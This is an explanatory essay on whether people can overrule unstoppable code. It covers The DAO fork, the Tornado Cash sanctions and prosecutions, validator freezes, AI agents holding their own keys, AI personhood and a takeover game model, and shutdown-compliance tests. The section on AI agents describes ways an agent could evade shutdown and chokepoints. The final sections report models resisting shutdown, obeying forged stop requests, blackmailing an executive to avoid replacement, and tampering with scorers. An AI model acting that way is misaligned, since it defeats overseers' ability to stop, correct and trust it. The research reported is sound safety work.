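A public blockchain is a ledger that thousands of independent computers, called nodes, copy and check. Nobody can rewrite an entry unless most of the network accepts the change, and there is no registrar whom a court could order to correct one, as there is for a land register. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. The nodes run it exactly as written, so if its developers leave out a way to change or stop it, they cannot add one later. The DAO and Tornado Cash both ran on Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, whose currency is ether. Both are test cases for whether people can overrule a program that nobody operates.

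### How Ethereum reversed a theft

The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund without managers. In spring 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, which was worth roughly $150 million and made up about 14% of all ether. Investors received tokens and voted on which projects to fund.

An investor who disagreed with the majority could leave by splitting off a "child" fund. The contract handled a split in this order:

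1. It looked up the investor's balance and moved that share of the ether to the child fund.
2. It paid the investor any reward that was due.
3. It set the investor's balance to zero.

The DAO let investors split off their share of its ether, but it sent the ether before reducing their recorded balance. On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract also starts that contract's code. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a contract that responded to the payment by requesting the split again. The DAO still showed the full balance, so it sent the same amount again. An investor entitled to 100 ether who made the request 20 times would collect 2,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million. Reducing the balance before sending the ether would have prevented the theft.

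The stolen ether was in a child fund, whose rules locked it for about four weeks and then required another wait before any payout. Volunteers used the time to drain most of the remaining ether through the same flaw, before anyone else could steal it. Developers first proposed that miners, who at the time added blocks of transactions to the ledger, should refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. They dropped this plan when researchers noticed that an attacker could flood miners with transactions that took computation to check but cost nothing to send.

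The alternative was a *hard fork*, a change of rules that splits the network unless everyone adopts it. Developers wrote new software that, at block 1,920,000, would move the ether in The DAO and its child funds to a new contract without the attacker's consent. The new contract's only function was to pay investors one ether for every 100 tokens. The fork left unrelated transactions as they were and did not rewind the ledger.

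In an informal online vote weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but voters held only about 5.5% of all ether. The vote was not binding, and the outcome depended on which software people ran. The most popular program supported the fork unless its user chose otherwise. When the fork took effect on 20 July, miners with about 85% of mining power followed it.

The rest continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Its supporters pointed out that The DAO's own terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language, so in their view the attacker had used the fund as written. They also feared that reversing one transaction would lead to demands to reverse others. Within days the exchange Poloniex began trading the old ledger's currency, which gave it a price. The attacker kept 3.6 million ether on that ledger but not on the new one.

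Developers, miners and exchanges did all of this without a court order. The first major official finding came a year later, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the tokens were securities but brought no charges.

People could overrule the code with a fork in 2016 only because the stolen ether had stayed in one place and a large share of the community wanted it back. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Some people called for another fork, but Ethereum developers rejected the idea because the hackers had begun moving the money at once and thousands of applications now depended on the ledger. A reversal would have disrupted far more people than the 2016 fork did.

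### A mixer without an operator

Anyone can read Ethereum's ledger, so a person who knows your address can see what you receive and spend. Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of a payment. It accepts only fixed amounts, such as 1 or 100 ether, because an unusual deposit would be easy to match to its withdrawal.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains how Tornado Cash works. The user's computer generates a secret number and derives a code from it, called a commitment. The user sends 1 ether and the commitment to the 1-ether pool, which adds the commitment to its list. Later the user submits a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the user knows the secret behind some unspent commitment on the list without revealing which one. The pool checks the proof and sends 1 ether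 to a new address chosen by the user. If 1,000 people have deposits in the pool, an observer with no other clues has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose money came out.

A new address holds no ether to pay the network's transaction fee, and sending it ether from an old address would link the two. To get around this, third parties called *relayers* submit the withdrawal and keep a small part of it, perhaps 0.02 ether.

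Tornado Cash's developers could at first update its pools. They gave up this power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). Holders of a token called TORN could still vote on optional features, such as the register of relayers. In May 2023 an attacker gained full control of that voting system but still could not alter the pools.

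### What the sanctions reached

On 8 August 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the amount laundered through it at more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that $7 billion was roughly the total ever sent through the mixer, and that at least $1.5 billion of it came from crime.

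Since September 2022, Ethereum has relied on *validators*, who deposit ether as security, instead of miners. Specialised firms called builders usually assemble the blocks, and the validator whose turn it is, called the proposer, picks one. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, measured who cooperated with the sanctions on Tornado Cash and found that participants further from the user cooperated less.

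| Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|
| Website operators | The main Tornado Cash sites went offline |
| Exchanges | Some blocked transactions with the listed addresses |
| Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC | It froze about $75,000 of USDC held at those addresses |
| Builders | From late August 2023, those responsible for 89% of blocks left out Tornado Cash transactions |
| Proposers | The two largest, with 40% of blocks, kept accepting them, while some others never did |
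| Nodes | They made no visible effort to reject blocks that contained them |
| The pools | They kept running |

Some builders began excluding Tornado Cash transactions soon after a Texas court upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues infer that doubts about OFAC's authority had kept them from doing so earlier. Money does not seem to explain why other builders kept including the transactions, since blocks that contained them earned lower priority fees than other blocks.

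Even so, leaving transactions out of most blocks only delays them. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If a share *s* of blocks excludes a transaction, and each block is an independent chance, the average wait is

12 / (1 − *s*) seconds.

At 89% this comes to just under two minutes, and at 99% to 20 minutes. The transactions would stop entirely only if most validators refused to build on any block that contained one. But by late 2023 a single firm, Titan Builder, was assembling most of the blocks that still included them. If Titan had stopped including them, users would have had to rely on much smaller builders or on proposers who build their own blocks.

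The sanctions had a much larger effect on users. Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Cristodaro and colleagues found that activity fell by more than 90% within a month on each of the three blockchains they studied. Their baseline is the busy months before the sanctions, whereas Brownworth and colleagues average over a period that begins in January 2020, which may explain some of the difference.

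The two studies disagree more seriously about the money left in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues report that balances later recovered in every Ethereum pool except the largest, while Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools together lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Most of the value was in the largest pool, so the total could shrink even while the smaller pools grew. A mixer hides people only among its other users, so a shrinking pool offers less privacy, which gives the remaining users a reason to leave.

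Neither study shows which users left. The users OFAC most wanted to stop, such as North Korea, had less reason than other users to obey the sanctions. United Nations monitors reported that North Korea laundered $147.5 million through Tornado Cash in March 2024, 19 months after the sanctions began.

### Why a court said nobody owned the pools

Six users sued, with support from the exchange Coinbase. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The Texas court ruled for the government, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

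The main sanctions statute, from 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have some control over it, above all the right to exclude others. He found that the Tornado Cash pools didn't qualify because nobody could exclude anyone from them. The government argued that OFAC's definition of property included contracts and services. Willett responded that a contract needs two parties, and that someone using an unchangeable program has no second party to contract with. He also reasoned that a service involves human effort, and that the pools were tools for providing a service.

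The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which also makes sales without a human present. But a vending machine's owner can restock, unplug or destroy it. Tornado Cash's developers had no such control over the pools and could not keep North Korea out even if they wanted to.

The ruling covers only unchangeable contracts, so the government might still block a contract that somebody can update. The court also left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could sanction, and suggested that Congress could amend the statute. Willett acknowledged the downsides of leaving unchangeable contracts outside OFAC's authority.

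Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the government chose not to appeal. The U.S. Department of the Treasury told the Texas court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March. The department cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). It argued that the removal ended the case, but the users wanted a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In April 2025, the judge declared the listing unlawful and barred OFAC from enforcing it.

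Cristodaro and colleagues followed the three blockchains until June 2025 and saw no lasting rebound in transactions or new users. The order could not switch off the system, but it did lasting damage to it, even though a court later found the order unlawful.

### Prosecuting the people who wrote it

Governments could still prosecute the developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, two days after the US sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that he could not control what users did with the pools. The judges replied that he had helped design them that way and could have built in safeguards against abuse. In February 2025 a court released him with an electronic tag while he prepared his appeal.

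US prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. Semenov has not faced trial. He stayed on the sanctions list when the software came off it, according to *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* by the DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for decentralised finance. At Storm's trial in New York, prosecutors concentrated on what he could still influence, such as the website and the relayer system, and on his profits from TORN. On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

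Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges, even though a senior Justice Department official had said in August 2025 that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

The Dutch judges and the Fifth Circuit both accepted that nobody could stop the Tornado Cash pools. The Fifth Circuit concluded that the sanctions statute therefore did not cover the pools, while the Dutch judges held it against Pertsev that he had helped to make them unstoppable. These positions are compatible because the Fifth Circuit was ruling on the pools themselves and the Dutch judges on Pertsev's choices. Together, the rulings give developers whom the police can find a reason to keep some control over their code.

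Ordinary mixers are easier for authorities to target because they depend on an operator. Roman Sterlingov ran one called Bitcoin Fog, where customers sent bitcoin to the operator and got different coins back. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Tornado Cash's pools kept running after its developers were arrested because they had never needed an operator.

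### Freezing stolen money by vote

Some newer networks make intervention easier. On 22 May 2025 an attacker stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but Sui's validators froze the other $160 million or so by ignoring transactions from the attacker's addresses.

This worked because a transaction on Sui needs approval from validators who hold more than two-thirds of the *stake*, the currency committed to securing the network. Validators with just over a third can therefore block a transaction, whereas on Ethereum one willing builder and one willing proposer can get it through. A week later, validators and other holders with about 91% of the stake voted to return the money. A software update then moved it without the attacker's key, much as Ethereum's fork had done in 2016, but Sui did not split as Ethereum had.

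In April 2026 attackers stole about $290 million from KelpDAO, a service for people who earn interest on ether. Some 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, ended up on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has an elected security council of 12 members, any nine of whom can take emergency action. The council moved the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it. It had information from law enforcement about who the attackers were, but it acted under Arbitrum's rules without waiting for a court order.

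Victims welcomed both freezes. Critics objected that people who can seize a thief's money can also seize anyone else's, and that governments will learn whom to ask for a seizure. A council's keys are also a target for thieves.

### The lesson each side takes

People who trust legal powers can point out that the sanctions removed most of Tornado Cash's activity without changing its code. Users needed websites, exchanges and block builders, whose owners feared prosecution. Sui's validators could freeze stolen money by ignoring the thief's transactions, and nine council members were enough to move stolen money on Arbitrum.

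Sceptics can reply that this is only power over the people around the code. The pools never stopped, North Korea kept using them, and enforcement depended on human chokepoints that engineers are trying to remove. Ethereum's developers treat the concentration of builders as a flaw, and have worked on designs that would force validators to include transactions that builders leave out. The people at the chokepoints also didn't always act as the law intended. Builders waited a year for a court ruling, and the largest proposers carried on regardless.

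The evidence favours the first side where the aim is to make a service unpopular, and the second where the aim is to stop a determined user. Infrastructure partly resembles the first case, because a utility or bank is large and visible, and would be very unlikely to keep using a system its regulator had banned. But people who stopped using Tornado Cash lost only some privacy, while a city that depended on unstoppable code for its electricity could not stop using it so easily.

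### AI agents that hold their own keys

A developer can give an AI agent the private key to a blockchain address, and the agent can then make payments without a bank. The developer can also generate the key inside a sealed part of a computer chip, so no human ever sees it. As with Tornado Cash, nobody can order such an agent's payments reversed. To stop them, a government would have to turn to exchanges, token issuers like Circle, or validators.

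Unlike the pools, the agent needs its own computer. Ethereum's nodes run a smart contract as part of running the ledger, but a large AI model needs far more computing power than a blockchain can provide. It runs on particular servers, which somebody owns and can switch off. In the Fifth Circuit's terms, the agent is more like the vending machine, so the ruling would probably not protect it from sanctions.

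Switching off an AI agent does not recover the money it controls. If only the agent had the key, its assets would stay at their current address unless validators moved them.

Tornado Cash's pools did nothing until a user sent them a deposit or a proof, so they could not respond to the sanctions. An AI agent could respond by opening new addresses when an exchange blocked the old ones, renting servers in another country, or paying a person to run a website. This makes it harder to contain at chokepoints that worked against fixed code. The agent could also place money in an unchangeable contract that pays anyone who hosts a copy of the agent, so that people would still have a reason to start a new server after one was shut down.

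An owner can avoid much of this by keeping the agent's money in a smart contract with limits. Suppose the contract lets the agent spend $10,000 a day freely but holds larger payments for 48 hours, during which a person with a second key can cancel them. This waiting period serves the same purpose as the one that saved The DAO's investors. If the agent goes wrong and the owner notices within two days, the loss is at most about $20,000, however much the account contains.

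The person with the second key must still be able to see what the agent is doing. Bybit required several employees to approve large transfers. They approved the one that cost it $1.5 billion because hackers had altered the software that displayed the transfer, so it looked like a routine payment.

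## Whether AI systems can hold property, and whether they would respect human property

An AI agent with the only key to a blockchain address controls the money there but has no legal title to it. The law treats the agent itself as property. According to Salib and Goldstein (2026) in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AI system in the United States has no rights or duties, and its owner may copy, change or delete it at will. It therefore cannot own property, enforce a contract or sue.

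The legal reply to fears of an AI takeover starts from this rule. But there may be ways around it, and Salib and Goldstein think the rule gives capable AI systems a reason to attack their owners.

### State bans on AI personhood

Courts have mostly considered the legal status of AI in disputes over inventions. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. The UK court also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine.

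Some US legislators want to settle the wider question of AI personhood in advance. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports bills against it in 12 states since 2022.

- Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have enacted bans. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Tennessee's legislature had passed its bill.
- Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but AI Frontiers did not list it as law in September.
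- Legislators in Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Wisconsin have proposed bans.
- A Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September 2026 that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, as James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports.

The bans have little immediate effect because AI systems have no rights to lose. The main purpose of the bans is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. Some of the newer bills would also bar AI systems from holding corporate office, but AI Frontiers points out that the enacted laws do not address whether an AI may run a company, which is already a legal person.

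### Nominees and companies run by AI

The simplest way around the rule is a human *nominee*, someone who holds an asset in their own name on another's behalf. A nominee could open a bank account, sign a lease and follow an AI's instructions. But the nominee would be the legal owner, and the AI could not sue if the nominee kept the money.

An AI system has already come close to holding property. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey created, and fans later sent it cryptocurrency tokens. Ayrey has since set up a non-profit organisation to hold the chatbot's assets.

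People have also tried letting an AI run a business that humans own. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but the owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can write most of its rules themselves, and could tell a human manager to do whatever a program recommends.

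Delaware may soon allow this openly. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. An AIC could own property and sue in its own name, but it would have a single member, either a person or a Delaware company. Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate the agent. The bill would also create a presumption that an agent intended whatever it did, making it harder for a company to argue that software has no intentions.

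Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would drive such businesses offshore or onto anonymous networks, where no court could reach them. They propose a supervised 30-month test that would exclude banking. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that both have a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is the state official who would run the test, and Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading its development.

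In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn.

Companies of this kind could weaken liability. Claudio Zucca's paper on AI personhood, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), warns that an owner could split one business into many poorly funded ones, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a $50 million business became ten companies worth $5 million each, any of which could cause a billion-dollar blackout. In the accident model used earlier for liability, an owner with less than $10 million to lose spends nothing on safety, so none of the ten companies would spend anything on it.

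### Companies with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that an LLC might not need an owner at all. His method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement, which contains its internal rules, commits it to following a particular program's decisions.
3. The founder transfers money and the software to the company.
4. The founder resigns, and the company continues without members.

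Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern interpreted the model statute behind many of these laws as letting an LLC's operating agreement override that rule. Two LLCs that owned each other might also avoid dissolution.

Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would accept an outcome the statutes' drafters had never intended. Lynn LoPucki thought the method would work and found that alarming, because criminals could use such companies, and states that compete for incorporation fees would have little reason to stop them. No court is known to have ruled on whether it works.

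Government Technology reports that, according to Patibanda-Sanchez, an AI agent probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because the state's rules contain various "human touches". Bayern's method avoids this problem because a human starts the company. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay and a co-author likewise argued that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI from *operating* a company with no human in charge.

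Bank rules are a more practical obstacle. When a company opens its first account, a US bank must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one individual who manages or controls it. A memberless company would have no owners to name, but it would still need a human for the second requirement. A nominee could fill that role, and the bank might not discover that an AI made all the decisions.

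Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and since November 2025 it has required directors to verify their identities. The United States had planned to collect the names of most companies' *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country.

An AI agent that holds cryptocurrency in its own wallet avoids these checks until it deals with a bank or an exchange that identifies its customers. Agents already make payments from such wallets, but if a thief took the money, only a human or a company could sue.

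In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) want the law to require that AI systems be registered and kept under human control. They argue that giving AI almost any rights, including by allowing companies with no humans in them, would lead towards human disempowerment.

### Why AI systems might respect human property

All of this assumes that AI systems need legal rights to get what they want. A system that could take assets by force might not need them, so it also matters whether it would have a reason to leave human property alone.

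In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compares living among capable robots to choosing a country to move to. A worker would want useful trading partners and protection from theft, and would care much less about the inhabitants' values. Once robots far surpass humans, people will be more like retirees, who have few skills to sell and mainly need others to respect their savings. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, Hanson expects those savings to buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

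But Hanson does not explain why robots would keep one law for everyone.

Salib and Goldstein look for a reason in trade. They model humans and AI systems as two players who can either attack or leave each other alone. Attacks by humans include shutting down or retraining an AI, while an attack by an AI means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. Each cell in the payoff table gives the humans' payoff first.

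| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law creates this situation. An AI with goals of its own can expect its owner to replace it, with the support of courts and police, so the threat of further punishment does little to deter it.

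A contract between the two sides not to attack would not work either, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

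This makes peace possible but not certain, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth *V* in total to each side, and a player believes the other will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is worth *pV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Cooperation therefore pays only if

*p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

| Trades expected | Value of peace to each side | Confidence needed in the other side |
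|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | about 4% |

Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even if AI systems have rights, and they see law as a way for humans and AI systems to coordinate on peace.

Impatience is a bigger problem than the paper allows. The paper leaves it out of the simple model and suggests that it would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is worth more than that. Trades might be only seconds apart, though, and the loss of value from one to the next could then be much smaller.

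### Whether AI systems must need human workers

The trading argument works in the long run only if humans still have something to sell. Humans could sell land and other resources for a while, but Salib and Goldstein accept that these sales would stop protecting humans once AI systems had bought what they wanted. They therefore rely on human labour, which they think could stay valuable even if AI systems became better than humans at every task.

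Their reason is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour is still better off paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans do not need chips to live. But if energy were scarce, humans would compete with the AI for it, and the AI would have a reason to take it and let them starve.

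In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that if AI systems owned property, humans would have some protection for their own, even if they did no work and lived entirely on rents and dividends. In his view, secure property is a convention that owners maintain because each fears being the next victim. If some AI systems seized human assets, the others would have to wonder whether their own were safe. They would invest less, which would leave even the successful thieves with less to buy.

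Assadi uses Alaska as an example. Its wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take it all. He thinks they refrain mainly because taking it would destroy confidence in property everywhere. He also cites the Bolsheviks' seizures of industry and crops between 1918 and 1921, after which the economy collapsed, though the civil war makes it hard to say how much of the collapse the seizures caused.

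The two accounts also treat alignment differently. Salib and Goldstein take an AI's goals as given, while Assadi argues that letting AI systems keep their wages would give companies a commercial reason to train systems that wanted to pay back the cost of creating them.

Assadi admits that his argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else, because it would have no other owners to worry about. He puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5–10%, partly because he thinks the supply of chips could not grow fast enough to support one. He last edited the post in January 2026, and some of his examples of what AI cannot do already look dated. His argument also fails if AI systems can coordinate perfectly, but he expects them to have trouble verifying one another's promises. Neural networks are hard to inspect, and an enforcer that the systems built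 together could contain a hidden back door.

### How humans could still lose their assets

AI systems could protect one another's property without protecting that of humans. People similarly buy and sell forests without regard for the animals living there, and landowners don't worry that this puts their own property rights at risk. AI systems might be just as confident that disregarding human property wouldn't endanger their own.

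Assadi replies that humans don't trade with animals mostly because the two cannot communicate. Ants could clean pipes for us if we could explain the job and agree on a price. He adds that Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't take his stock. But Amazon and the ice cream seller share a legal system that neither can easily rewrite.

This objection has more historical support than Assadi allows. In 1918 the US government sold the American business of the German company Bayer, which it had seized as enemy property, and other owners in America did not conclude that their property would be seized next. Assadi himself discusses the seizure of Native American land, and argues that breaking treaties had a drawback because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. But settlers kept buying and improving land. Owners can apparently tolerate a great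 deal of theft from others if they trust that they won't be treated the same way.

Assadi's reply is stronger if the transition is gradual. If many different AI systems join human organisations over decades, the division between humans and AI may be only one of several possible divisions, and denying AI systems rights could make it more prominent. An older model might also worry that newer ones would treat it as it had treated humans. He accepts that seizure is more likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems appears suddenly.

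Wealthy AI systems, or companies acting for them, could also reduce human wealth without theft, by lobbying for taxes and planning rules that hurt human owners. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves. They also point out that foreign companies have secure contracts and property in the United States without having the vote, so property rights for AI need not bring political rights. But a company can influence legislators without voting. Assadi's Alaska example applies better to a sudden confiscation, which would frighten everyone, than to a slow one. A tax that shrank human wealth by 2% a year would halve it in about 34 years, and investors might get used to it.

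Humans could also sell what they own through a series of individually reasonable bargains. Congress began dividing tribal land into individual plots in 1887, and by 1934 Native American landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The government sold much of the land as "surplus", while individual owners lost more through sales, fraud and unpaid taxes. Congress then restricted further sales.

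Hanson would answer that people who keep their savings invested can live well in a growing economy, even as [dilution](#) reduces their share of it.

That protects someone who owns shares, but not someone who has sold them to pay for food or energy that AI buyers have made expensive. Trusts that cannot sell their assets would reduce this risk, though their beneficiaries would be less free to use their own property.

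### An AI supplier that can refuse to work

Giving AI systems rights would create a problem for infrastructure even if every system respected human ownership. A right to make contracts includes a right to refuse them. A utility can now run its dispatch software, subject to its agreement with the vendor. If the software could contract for itself, it could demand a higher price or leave when its contract expired, and a utility with no other way to run dispatch would have to pay the higher price.

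The right to sue for damage might also complicate an emergency shutdown. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law could permit a mandatory off-switch even for an AI with a right to continued existence, as long as the shutdown was normally reversible and the operator saved the system's weights and state. A utility could then suspend its dispatch system before resolving any claim for compensation.

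## What tests show about AI systems obeying authorised people

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Complying with the order did not depend on how the models behaved, because Anthropic could stop serving them.

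A utility may need its AI system to help with its own shutdown. Cutting off dispatch software mid-shift is risky, so managers would rather tell it to stop, hand over to staff and report what it has left unfinished. If the software ignores these instructions, managers must either cut it off abruptly or leave it running.

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases involving AI agents or physical harm mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority to stop it.

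### Whether models stop when told to

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models using recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks. They cut each recording off partway, inserted a request to stop and noted what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of 150 tasks, six wordings of the request, ten points of interruption and the seven models.

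The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a set of software bugs, 3.6% of those on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those using recorded conversations with real developers. Most models did worse in a smaller set of runs with no signature check available. The table gives the results for command-line tasks. For the last column, the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the model read, so the model should not have stopped.

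| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

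A model that readily obeys its operator may also obey an intruder if it has no way to verify authority. This is dangerous for a utility, since a forged message could halt dispatch as effectively as a real one. A signature check is a small burden by comparison, and it requires the utility to decide in advance who holds the key.

The wording of the request also affected the failure rate. When models had no signature check, 31.1% of the command-line tests failed if the request included a warning that the model had nearly used up its computing budget, but only 3.1% failed if it included notice of an emergency halt by a human overseer. Kimi K3 responded to the budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

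The model did not always comply after confirming the operator's authority. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures, or about 180 cases in 21,000, came after the model had verified the signature. Some of the failures in these conversations were probably misunderstandings, because in nearly a fifth of them the model agreed to stop but chose "postpone".

Small failure rates add up when a company runs many agents. If a utility had 200 agents and each had an independent 1.4% chance of ignoring a stop request, the chance that at least one would keep working is about 94%. Repeating the request might stop the remaining agents, but someone would have to know which ones were still working. In most of the failures on the programming benchmarks, the model silently continued its task.

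An earlier experiment caused more alarm. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems, warned them that their computer was about to shut down, and counted a model as resisting if it answered later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. It describes most of the results for twelve of the models as closer to evidence against widespread resistance. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already suggested that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

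Confusion explains less of the behaviour in a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, published by Anthropic. They placed 16 models in a fictional company where each could read and send emails. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Such behaviour could also occur without a threat of replacement, when the company's new plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Models facing neither pressure behaved normally. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

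### Cheating and unreported problems

People in charge also need agents to follow rules when nobody is enforcing them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

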